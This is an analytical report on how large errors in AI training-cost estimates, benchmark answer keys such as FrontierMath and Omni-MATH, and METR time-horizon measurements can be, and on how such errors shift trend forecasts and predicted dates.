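The $90 million excludes staff costs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that staff pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49% of the total development cost of each of four models.

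Figures from the same study give a rough estimate of what the whole V3 project cost. Cottier and colleagues assume that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run, which for V3 would cost $7 million to $22 million at DeepSeek's rental price. If staff made up the same share of the cost as in the four models, the total would be about $9 million to $44 million. This range could be too low, because the multiplier comes mostly from models of 2020 to 2022, and DeepSeek had developed some of V3's main techniques for earlier models. Still, it suggests that $5.6 million understates the project's cost by a factor of about 2 to 8, less than an order of magnitude. The gap reaches a factor of 100 only if the comparison includes hardware that DeepSeek used for other things.

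The choice of cost measure has little effect on a growth forecast if every model is measured the same way. Cottier and colleagues found that amortised costs grew 2.4-fold a year, and cloud prices and acquisition costs 2.5-fold. Mixing measures causes much larger errors. A chart that used the $800 million acquisition cost for GPT-4 and the $5.6 million cloud price for DeepSeek-V3 would show costs falling 140-fold in less than two years. Using the cloud price for both gives a 14-fold fall.

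The choice of cost measure also changes the predicted date of the first billion-dollar training run. Extrapolating from GPT-4 in March 2023 at each measure's own growth rate gives a date of about November 2026 by amortised cost, December 2025 by cloud price, and June 2023 by acquisition cost.

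## How far can faulty test questions move a benchmark score?

Most benchmark scores are percentages, so a score above 10% can't be ten times too low. If a model gets 60% on a test where it deserved 90%, its score is too low by a factor of 1.5, a small error next to those in compute and cost figures. But its measured error rate is four times too high, at 40% instead of 10%.

Odds show the size of such an error better. A model's odds are the share of questions it gets right divided by the share it gets wrong, so 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 and 90% to odds of 9, six times as high. Odds have no upper limit, and they suit forecasting because scores often rise along an S-shaped curve that becomes a straight line when plotted as the logarithm of the odds. Whether an error changes the ranking of the models also matters, since many readers use benchmarks only to compare models.

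### The errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with mathematicians, using funding from OpenAI. The first version had 350 problems. Tiers 1 to 3 contained 300, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contained 50 research-level problems. A model submits its answer as a short Python function, and a script checks the result. Epoch AI has published only 12 problems.

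When Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, announced the benchmark, they reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Later estimates were very different:

| Date | Share of problems with errors | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 5% | Second reviews of a random sample |
| October 2025 | 2% known, 10% assumed | Uncorrected errors found so far, and a cautious guess |
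| May 2026 | About a third, all fatal | Flags from an AI-assisted review |
| June 2026 | 42% | Completed audit |

The May figure comes from a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, which added that most of the flags were probably valid. The corrected version of 12 June fixed 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 147 in total, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The error rate was 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% in Tier 4.

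The 2024 estimate of the error rate was therefore about 8 times too low. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew about only a twentieth or so of the errors. That undercount is proportionally larger than any error that faulty questions can cause in a score above 5%.

Several things probably hid the errors. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve and the hardest take days, so a reviewer reading someone else's solution can easily miss a mistake. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Most outside mathematicians also couldn't check the problems because they were secret, though publishing them might not have been enough. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one of the public problems had a misprinted statement until January 2026, almost eleven months after the date in the name of the problem set. Several models had been giving the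 right answer to the problem as printed.

The errors were harder to see when models were weak. None of the six models that Epoch AI tested for the November 2024 launch solved more than 2% of the problems, so when a model's answer differed from the stored answer, the model was almost certainly wrong. Once models could solve most of the problems without errors, a disagreement became a good reason to check the stored answer. This may be why the AI-assisted review found so many errors that the human reviewers had missed.

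### Scores before and after the correction

Epoch AI found that all the models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

These are the scores on the first version that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed in April 2026. The last column shows what each Tier 1–3 score would become if a third of the problems could never earn a point and the model did equally well on the rest:

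| Model | Tier 4 | Tiers 1–3 | Tiers 1–3, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | 52.4% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 51.7% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38.0% | 50.0% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.1% | 47.6% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.9% | 43.8% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 36.9% | 55% |

The adjustment uses a third, the share of problems with fatal errors, instead of the full 43%. If the models had lost a point on every faulty problem, GPT-5.5 Pro would have solved about 91% of the sound ones, more than Fable 5 solved on the corrected version. But some of the faulty problems were probably still possible to get right. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order of the models, which helps explain why the rankings held despite an error rate of 42%.

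The best Tier 4 score rose from 39.6% in April to 88% in June, but the June model, Fable 5, was both newer and tested on corrected questions. Separating the two effects requires a model tested on both versions, such as GPT-5 Pro. It scored 13% (6 of 48 private problems) on the first version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed the grading of one problem that GPT-5 Pro had solved, which should have raised its score to about 15%. On the corrected version it scored 19.5% (8 of 41), according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard that copies most of its figures from Epoch's data files.

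GPT-5 Pro's odds thus rose by a factor of about 1.7. This measures the correction only roughly, because the model's score rose by only two problems and the two tests weren't identical. Epoch AI had run the first test by hand in OpenAI's web app, where the model could search the web.

Stronger models stood to gain more from the corrections. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on Tier 4, or 17 of the 48 private problems, but only about 30 of the 48 were sound. If the model earned no points on faulty problems, it solved about 57% of the sound ones, and its odds of solving a sound problem were 2.4 times the odds implied by its published score. Its score on the corrected version would be even higher if the repaired problems were easier than average. By September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had solved all 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4. A model of the same ability might have scored little more than 60% on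 the first version.

The rankings are stable only within a single version. LLM Reference lists GPT-5.5 Pro's 39.6% from the first version alongside scores from the second, which places it 11th, just above Kimi K3's 39.0%. On the roughly 30 sound problems, GPT-5.5 Pro would score about 63% and rank 8th. This is a definition mismatch, because both scores are reported correctly but come from different tests.

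### How wrong answers bend a trend

On a test where guessing is nearly impossible, the effect of wrong stored answers follows from a simple formula:

measured score = (1 − share of wrong answers) × score on the sound questions

A model would rarely match a wrong answer key by luck on FrontierMath, because its designers aimed for less than a 1% chance of guessing any answer. Lucky matches would be more common on a multiple-choice test, so wrong answer keys would lower scores less.

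Suppose a third of the stored answers are wrong, and the best model's odds of solving a sound question quadruple every year:

| Year | Score on sound questions | Measured score | True odds | Measured odds | Odds too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 13% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.6× |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 1 | 0.5 | 2× |
| 2 | 80% | 53% | 4 | 1.1 | 3.5× |
| 3 | 94% | 63% | 16 | 1.7 | 9.5× |
| 4 | 98% | 66% | 64 | 1.9 | 34× |

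The models improve at the same rate throughout, but their measured odds triple in the first year and rise by only 13% in the last. A forecaster who saw only the measured scores would probably conclude that progress had stalled at about 65%. The same wrong answers distort the odds very little while models are weak, but by more than an order of magnitude once they pass about 94% on the sound questions.

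Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) seems to have been affected by this problem. It examined how many of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 any model had solved. A single run of GPT-5 solved 29%, and 32 runs together solved 46%. The first doubling of runs added 5.4 percentage points and the last only 1.5, so GPT-5's total appeared to be levelling off below 50%. Together, 127 runs of many models solved 165 problems, or 57%.

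Epoch AI estimated that further runs of all these models would level off below 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of the models' reach. But if a third of the 290 problems had fatal errors, no model could have earned a point on about 97 of the 125 unsolved ones. That would leave about 28 sound problems unsolved, or 10% of the set.

As a further check, Epoch AI picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none. The problems may have been too hard, but wrong stored answers would explain the result equally well. At the error rate above, we would expect about eight of the ten to have been faulty.

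Wrong answers in an answer key can also make a good forecast look bad. In October 2025, Epoch AI projected that the best score on FrontierMath would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. If a third of the problems couldn't earn a point, no model could have scored above about 67%, so the forecast could not have come true on the first version of the test. In late April, the best score in OpenAI's comparison was 52.4%. Epoch AI then corrected the test, and Fable 5 scored 87% more than two weeks before the end of June. The forecast was partly lucky, since it extrapolated from scores that were too low.

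Anyone who checked the forecast in the spring against a copy of the data would have seen only the depressed scores. One such copy is Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), archived on 17 April, which takes its figures from Epoch.

### Omni-MATH and the automated judge

Another audit found fewer faulty questions but a serious problem with the grading. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level math problems. A mathematician checked each one twice. The revised set, Omni-MATH-2, has edits to 647 problems (14.6%).

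The 14.6% isn't comparable with FrontierMath's 42%, because many of the edits only repaired formatting. Ballon and colleagues marked 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary automatic grading:

- 115 asked for a proof, although the judge compares only final answers.
- 61 came with an image, which was usually missing.
- 54 asked for an estimate, which the original contest had scored by how close it was.
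- 25 were unusable, for example because they were empty or contained their own solution.

(A few problems belong to more than one group.)

Most of these faults lower scores. On 28 of the image problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to solve them, and the automated judges marked nearly all of these replies wrong. But faulty questions can also raise a score. One problem asked for the smallest positive integer that appeared nowhere in the question papers of a 2023 contest. GPT-5 answered correctly without seeing the papers, which suggests that its training data included the contest.

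The audit didn't systematically check the stored answers, so it can't rule out an error rate like FrontierMath's. Some errors in them still turned up when Ballon and colleagues compared two automated judges, language models used to check whether an answer matches the stored one. The judges were Omni-Judge, a small model built for this benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers to the 4,181 unmarked problems. In a sample of 100 disagreements, mathematicians found 11 wrong or incomplete stored answers and 3 badly posed problems.

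In the rest of the sample, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it treated equivalent expressions as different. For example, it rejected one fraction because the model had simplified it differently. The 96.4% rate applies only to cases where the two judges disagreed, which made up 8% of GPT-5's answers. If both judges were right whenever they agreed, Omni-Judge misgraded about 7% of GPT-5's answers.

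Even so, the choice of judge changed the ranking, with Gemini 3 Pro moving into first place when GPT-5 mini did the grading. The judges differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where one model scored 12 points lower under Omni-Judge. A judge that makes more mistakes on some models' answers than on others' distorts a comparison more than wrong stored answers that lower every model's score by about the same proportion.

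Older and easier tests have faults too. Ballon and colleagues cite a 2025 audit that found a notable share of errors in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and a 2022 review that found a 36% error rate in HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

### When the questions are right but the test differs

How someone runs a test can affect the score more than faulty questions do. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath. When Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The smaller o3-mini scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. OpenAI's scores were therefore 2.5 and 2.9 times as high as Epoch's, while fatal errors in a third of the questions lower a score by a factor of only 1.5.

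Epoch AI gives three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used better software around the model, let it compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch a later one of 290. If the later set included the earlier one, the change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, so o3 would have scored 16% on the larger set even if it had failed every added problem. A fourth reason, for o3, is that the released model was not the one OpenAI had previewed.

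Limits on computation can create a smaller gap within one organisation's results. Epoch AI originally stopped a model after 100,000 tokens per problem. GPT-5 scored 25% under that limit and 29% with ten times as many tokens. Some of the gain may be chance, because GPT-5 had reached the original limit on only 3% of the problems. Epoch adopted the higher limit in November 2025 and retested a selection of recent, high-scoring models. A trend line through both older and newer results therefore includes a small rise caused by the higher limit.

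Another concern is that OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of the first version and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the others. In Tier 4, the model scored 25% on the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55% on the other 20. Epoch AI did not consider either difference statistically significant, so the results give no clear sign that OpenAI's access raised the scores.

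Technical failures matter most when a score is close to zero, where a tenfold error is possible. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, solving one of 48 problems. Network errors and timeouts interrupted eight others, which Epoch's procedure generally counted as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%, nine times its published score. But it solved only one of the other 40, and at that rate it would most likely have solved none of the eight.

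## How accurate are the time-horizon figures behind many recent forecasts?

METR's 50% time horizons probably aren't wrong by a factor of ten, although a time horizon could easily be that far off because, unlike a percentage score, it has no upper limit. The one calculation mistake METR has announced raised some of the horizons by up to 25%, and most of the methodological choices analysts have tested change them by less than a factor of two. Gaps of ten times or more mostly appear when people compare horizons for different kinds of work or horizons that are defined differently.

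### From pass rates to hours

METR's suite for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, which would take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR assumes that an AI model's chance of success depends on the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that near-duplicates don't dominate the result.

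When t equals h, the chance of success is 50% whatever the slope. Setting the chance to 80% instead gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its other figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The slope is therefore about 0.59, and the curve predicts:

| Length of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
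| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |
| 123 hours | 20% |

None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the last row is pure extrapolation. METR had no tasks long enough that Opus 4.6 would nearly always fail them, so the 50% point depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

METR calculates its error bars by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than ten times the lower end, although neither end differs from the estimate by a factor of ten.

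Running each task more times would not narrow the interval much, because repeated attempts usually give the same result. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that in 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed. If attempts were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. More tasks would help, but they are expensive to make.

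### The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software did not simply look for the best-fitting curve. For each model, it maximised:

10 × (fit to the results) − β²

The second term, the regularisation, penalises steep curves, so it pulled every slope towards zero. METR had no good reason for this. It now multiplies the fit term by 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty has no practical effect.

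The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The results fix the height of the curve best around the middle of the suite, so making the curve shallower roughly turns it around that point. Suppose that point is at one hour, and the penalty lowers the slope by 5%, from 0.60 to 0.57:

| | Success on one-hour tasks | 50% horizon at the right slope | 50% horizon at the lower slope | Change |
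|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 80% | 10.1 hours | 11.4 hours | +13% |
| Weak model | 20% | 6.0 minutes | 5.3 minutes | −11% |

The strong model's curve has to fall from 80% to 50%, so making it shallower moves the 50% crossing to a longer task. The weak model is already below 50% at one hour, so its curve crosses 50% at a shorter task, and making it shallower moves that crossing to an even shorter one. The weak model's 80% horizon is even further from the turning point, and it falls by 22%.

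METR's results followed this pattern. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a larger effect on earlier models' 80% horizons.

### Failures on easy tasks

The shape of the curve matters more than the penalty. AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures distort METR's curve. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a task, one failure counts against it ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted 50% chance. Fitting a shallower curve reduces the effect of these failures, but the curve then crosses 50% too far to the right.

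METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

METR then tried eleven other ways to fit the results, including curves with an upper limit below 100% and methods that assume no particular shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR compared the methods by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. Using the same slope for every AI model gave the best predictions. METR's figures imply that this method gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, so the published 12 hours may well be too high.

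Nguyen and Fithian improved on the shared-slope version by letting the curve bend. They found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Their method moves the horizons of some models from around GPT-4's time outside METR's 95% intervals, but it makes little difference for the strongest models.

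### Four tasks and a 40% drop

Descriptions and solutions for 34 of METR's tasks, about 15%, are public, so a model might have seen them in training. For most models, leaving these tasks out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on four of them:

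| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Solving programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing an embedding | 50% | 100% |

METR found no evidence of a leak, though this looks like one. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and in simple checks Opus 4.6 did not seem to have memorised them. In RE-Bench tasks the model has to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks of that kind. METR thinks the drop probably just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

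The same problem had come up a year earlier with shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of 1 to 4 hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

### How wrong are the human times?

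Every time horizon also depends on how long METR thinks each task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked usable timings for 29% of the tasks, or about 66, and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR measured the error in timed task lengths by comparing different people's times on the same task, and the error in estimated lengths by comparing researchers' estimates with the time someone later took to complete the task. About 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4.

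METR describes these errors with log-normal distributions. The standard deviation, in natural logarithms, is 0.78 for one timed attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. A factor of ten is 2.30 in natural logarithms, so a tenfold error is 2.30 ÷ 0.78 = 2.95 standard deviations for a timed attempt and 2.19 for an estimate. The shares of a bell curve that lie further out than this, in either direction, are 0.3% and 2.8%. The same calculation for smaller errors gives:

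| Source of the task length | Wrong by 2× or more | Wrong by 3× or more | Wrong by 10× or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One timed attempt | 37% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Average of two timed attempts | 21% | 5% | 0.003% |
| Researcher's estimate | 51% | 30% | 2.8% |

We should therefore expect about two of the 66 expert values to be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The number could be higher, because METR could measure the error only on tasks that someone had completed, and the tasks that nobody completed are probably harder to estimate. A statistician who works with METR had earlier recalled hearing that only 60% of estimates were within a factor of 3. If that were right, about 8% of estimates would be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

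The estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks, where errors distort the time-horizon figures most. According to the same statistician, only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human timings in early 2026.

The listed lengths of the longest tasks are also likely to be too high on average. A task listed at 20 hours might take 10 hours or 40. The suite has more 10-hour tasks than 40-hour ones, so more of the 20-hour listings are overestimates than underestimates. This raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models. When METR capped all lengths at 8 hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%.

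### Removing noise by adding more

Nobody knows the true lengths, so METR can't recalculate the horizons without the errors. It used a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which works backwards from the effect of making the errors worse:

1. Multiply the task lengths by random factors, with about as much variation as the errors they already contain. METR left out the very short tasks, which it had timed differently.
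2. Refit the curves, and repeat the process 200 times.
3. Do the same with larger and smaller amounts of added noise, and fit a trend of horizon against noise.
4. Extend the trend back past the real data to the point where there would be no noise.

METR assumes that noise multiplies the horizon by a constant factor for each unit added:

horizon with added noise = published horizon × e^(kλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise, as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and k comes from the simulations. Removing the original noise corresponds to λ = −1. For Opus 4.6, METR got 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure, so one unit of noise raises the horizon by a factor of about 1.6.

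The result is very uncertain. In METR's simulations, one unit of added noise sometimes had no effect on Opus 4.6's horizon and sometimes raised it by 150%, so METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. METR also had to guess the effect of removing noise, because no simulation can show it. With one of the shape-free methods, some fits never crossed 50%, so METR couldn't calculate a corrected 50% horizon.

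The corrections for Opus 4.6 overlap, so multiplying them together would exaggerate their effect. METR's combined results are more useful:

| Method | All tasks, corrected for noise | Private tasks only, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 7h 38m | 5h 20m |
| Upper limit of 99.5% on success | 7h 4m | 5h 9m |
| Same slope for every model | 7h 51m | 5h 36m |
| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis | 6h 49m | 5h 13m |

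The published 12 hours is 2.3 times the lowest of these figures, a difference of just over a third of an order of magnitude. That lowest figure is slightly below METR's 95% interval.

### Errors that affect every task

SIMEX treats the error in each task's length as independent, so it can't correct a bias that all the lengths share. For example, METR thinks its task lengths are probably too high because its contractors lack the background of someone who does similar work every day, and so may take longer.

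In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if every human time were wrong in the same direction by about as much as people typically differ from one another, all the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. That is as large as the combined effect of METR's corrections to the Opus 4.6 figure. But the error would shift every point on a logarithmic chart by the same distance, so the slope would not change. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

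Some biases raise the human times, but two of METR's choices lower them. METR averages only successful attempts, so a person who gives up after six hours doesn't count, even though the attempt suggests that the task takes longer than that. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which would undo at least half, but not all, of the 36% noise correction for Opus 4.6. METR left failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, so the right adjustment is probably smaller. METR also uses the geometric mean of people's times, and estimates that the ordinary average would make task lengths about 25% higher.

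A bias that grows with task length would be worse, because it would also change the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a similar concern that if METR's estimates for the long tasks without timings are consistently too high or too low, the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be partly wrong.

### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

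Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons overstate what models can do by about an order of magnitude, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of success on easy tasks of some length, 80% on typical ones and 20% on hard ones. If there are equal numbers of each, its average success rate is 65%, lower than its 80% on typical tasks.

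Moss thought METR was reporting the length at which a model passes a typical task 80% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported about 15 minutes, and Moss got 21 minutes for a typical task. Counting all tasks, Moss got 0.8 minutes, nearly 20 times less than METR's figure.

METR's researchers replied that their curve already includes the easy and hard tasks of each length. Moss accepted that METR's figures were not for typical tasks, but doubted that they properly represented the average over all tasks. The statistician who works with METR had done a similar analysis, also averaging over easy and hard tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent models. The difference probably arose because Moss's analysis didn't separate tasks with measured times from tasks with estimated times, so a bad estimate could appear as a real difference in difficulty.

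METR's later tests suggest that Moss's figures are wrong. One alternative method smooths success rates across tasks of similar length, without assuming an S-shaped curve. METR's results imply that this method puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 1 hour 7 minutes, close to the 1 hour 10 minutes from the usual curve. If Opus 4.6's average success rate had fallen to 80% on tasks of a few minutes, the smoothed rates should have shown it.

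The 80% horizon describes a model's reliability less accurately than the 50% horizon does. METR's curve has only two parameters, so results on long tasks affect the estimate for short ones. METR says it can't estimate 99% horizons without far more tasks, about 300 for each range of lengths.

### Above 16 hours

METR gave its warning about measurements above 16 hours when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The problem is that large differences between models produce only small differences in their scores. With Opus 4.6's slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon would pass 56% of 8-hour tasks, and a model with a 24-hour horizon would pass 66%. On 30 such tasks, doubling the horizon would add only three passes.

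METR had anticipated the problem, noting in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that people had completed most of the tasks behind the original horizons in 8 hours or less and that it would need much longer tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues use such tasks in their update of 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

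The new tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but their human times may be less accurate. Paying several professionals to spend a week or more on the same task is expensive, and Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. If the errors are as large as in METR's earlier estimates, about half of those lengths are wrong by a factor of two or more. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not rise with length in the same way beyond the old range. A 40-hour horizon measured on the new tasks may therefore not belong on the same trend line as the older models' horizons.

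### Shorter horizons for other kinds of work

METR's horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, a much larger difference than any correction it has considered. METR used the same method on different tasks, so the gap doesn't mean the headline figures are wrong. The models did much worse on the visual tasks, partly because they often misread what was on the screen. At the same ratio, a model with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for visual computer use. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

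A time horizon may not be meaningful for some work, because the time a task takes people doesn't predict whether a model can do it. METR found only a weak relationship between the two for questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of tasks from ordinary jobs.

Changing the definition of a time horizon can have an even larger effect. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* used METR's data to measure Claude relative to human performance and got a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. It warned against taking the number seriously and said the result showed the need for better human baselines.

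Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% success, the horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, or about 1.5 and 1.6 orders of magnitude. Naam converted these horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than taking them from METR's measurements, so the conversion could explain some of the gap. The rest is probably a real difference between the kinds of work. METR's older tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while research inside a company is often poorly defined and depends on knowledge of earlier work.

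## How much does a tenfold error move a trend or a predicted date?

At current growth rates, a tenfold error in the figure a forecast starts from moves the predicted date by about one to three years. If the erroneous figure is instead one of a hundred used to fit a trend line, the date moves by about a month. Errors distort the forecast much more when many figures are wrong in the same direction, or when the errors grow over time.

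### When the starting level is wrong

Suppose a quantity grows by g OOMs a year and has to rise by D OOMs to reach some threshold. It gets there after D ÷ g years. If the recorded starting level is too high by a factor k, the remaining distance looks shorter by log₁₀(k), so:

shift in the predicted date = log₁₀(k) ÷ g

A tenfold error is one order of magnitude (OOM). If the starting level is ten times too high, the predicted date is too early by 1.4 years at a growth rate of 0.7 OOMs a year, by 2.5 years at 0.4 and by 5 years at 0.2. If the starting level is ten times too low, the date is too late by the same amount.

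An error of a factor of two moves the date by exactly one doubling time, and a tenfold error moves it by 3.32 doubling times, because 2 to the power of 3.32 is 10. These are the shifts at recent growth rates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Quantity | Growth | Doubling time | Shift from a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon, latest reported rate | 10× a year | 3.6 months | 12 months |
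| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× a year | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× a year | 6.0 months | 20 months |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× a year | 7 months | 23 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× a year | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× a year | 9 months | 30 months |
| Cost of the most expensive training runs | 2.4× a year | 9.5 months | 32 months |

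The faster something grows, the less an error in its measured level shifts a predicted date. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a tenfold error in a horizon would have moved the predicted date by almost two years. Horizons now double faster, so the same error moves it by a year.

A tenfold error in GPT-4's cost has its full effect on the forecast of the first billion-dollar training run, because that forecast starts from GPT-4 alone. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, which puts the date at about November 2026. The date would move to April 2024 if GPT-4 had cost $400 million, and to mid-2029 if it had cost $4 million.

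A tenfold error in the starting level shifts the predicted date by 1.4 years however far away the threshold is, but the effect of a wrong growth rate increases with distance. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the yearly growth factor of frontier language models' compute. A thousandfold rise takes 5.0 years at the low end and 3.9 at the high end, a difference of 1.1 years, which is less than the shift from the level error. For a millionfold rise, the difference is 2.3 years.

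A tenfold error has a different effect on forecasts of how many models will pass a compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes growth of 4.6× a year and gives projections for several thresholds. If every compute figure were ten times too high, the projection for 10²⁷ FLOP would be the correct one for 10²⁶. The projected number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 would fall from over 200 to a little over 100, and the first would arrive about a year later.

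An error shared by every figure in a dataset doesn't change a predicted date if the threshold comes from the same data. For example, if every compute estimate is too high by the same factor, the predicted date for a model that uses 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 stays the same. But legal thresholds such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP are fixed numbers, so the same error would shift the predicted date for crossing them.

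### One wrong point in a fitted line

Most forecasters don't start from one model. They fit a straight line through many points on a logarithmic chart, usually by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope of that line is:

slope = sum of (distance from the mean date × log₁₀ of compute) ÷ sum of squared distances from the mean date

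Each point enters the top of the fraction once, multiplied by its distance in time from the mean date. If one point is wrong, the slope therefore changes by:

change in slope = error in OOMs × distance from the mean date ÷ sum of squared distances

An error at the mean date raises or lowers the whole line slightly but doesn't change its slope. An error at either end of the date range changes the slope the most.

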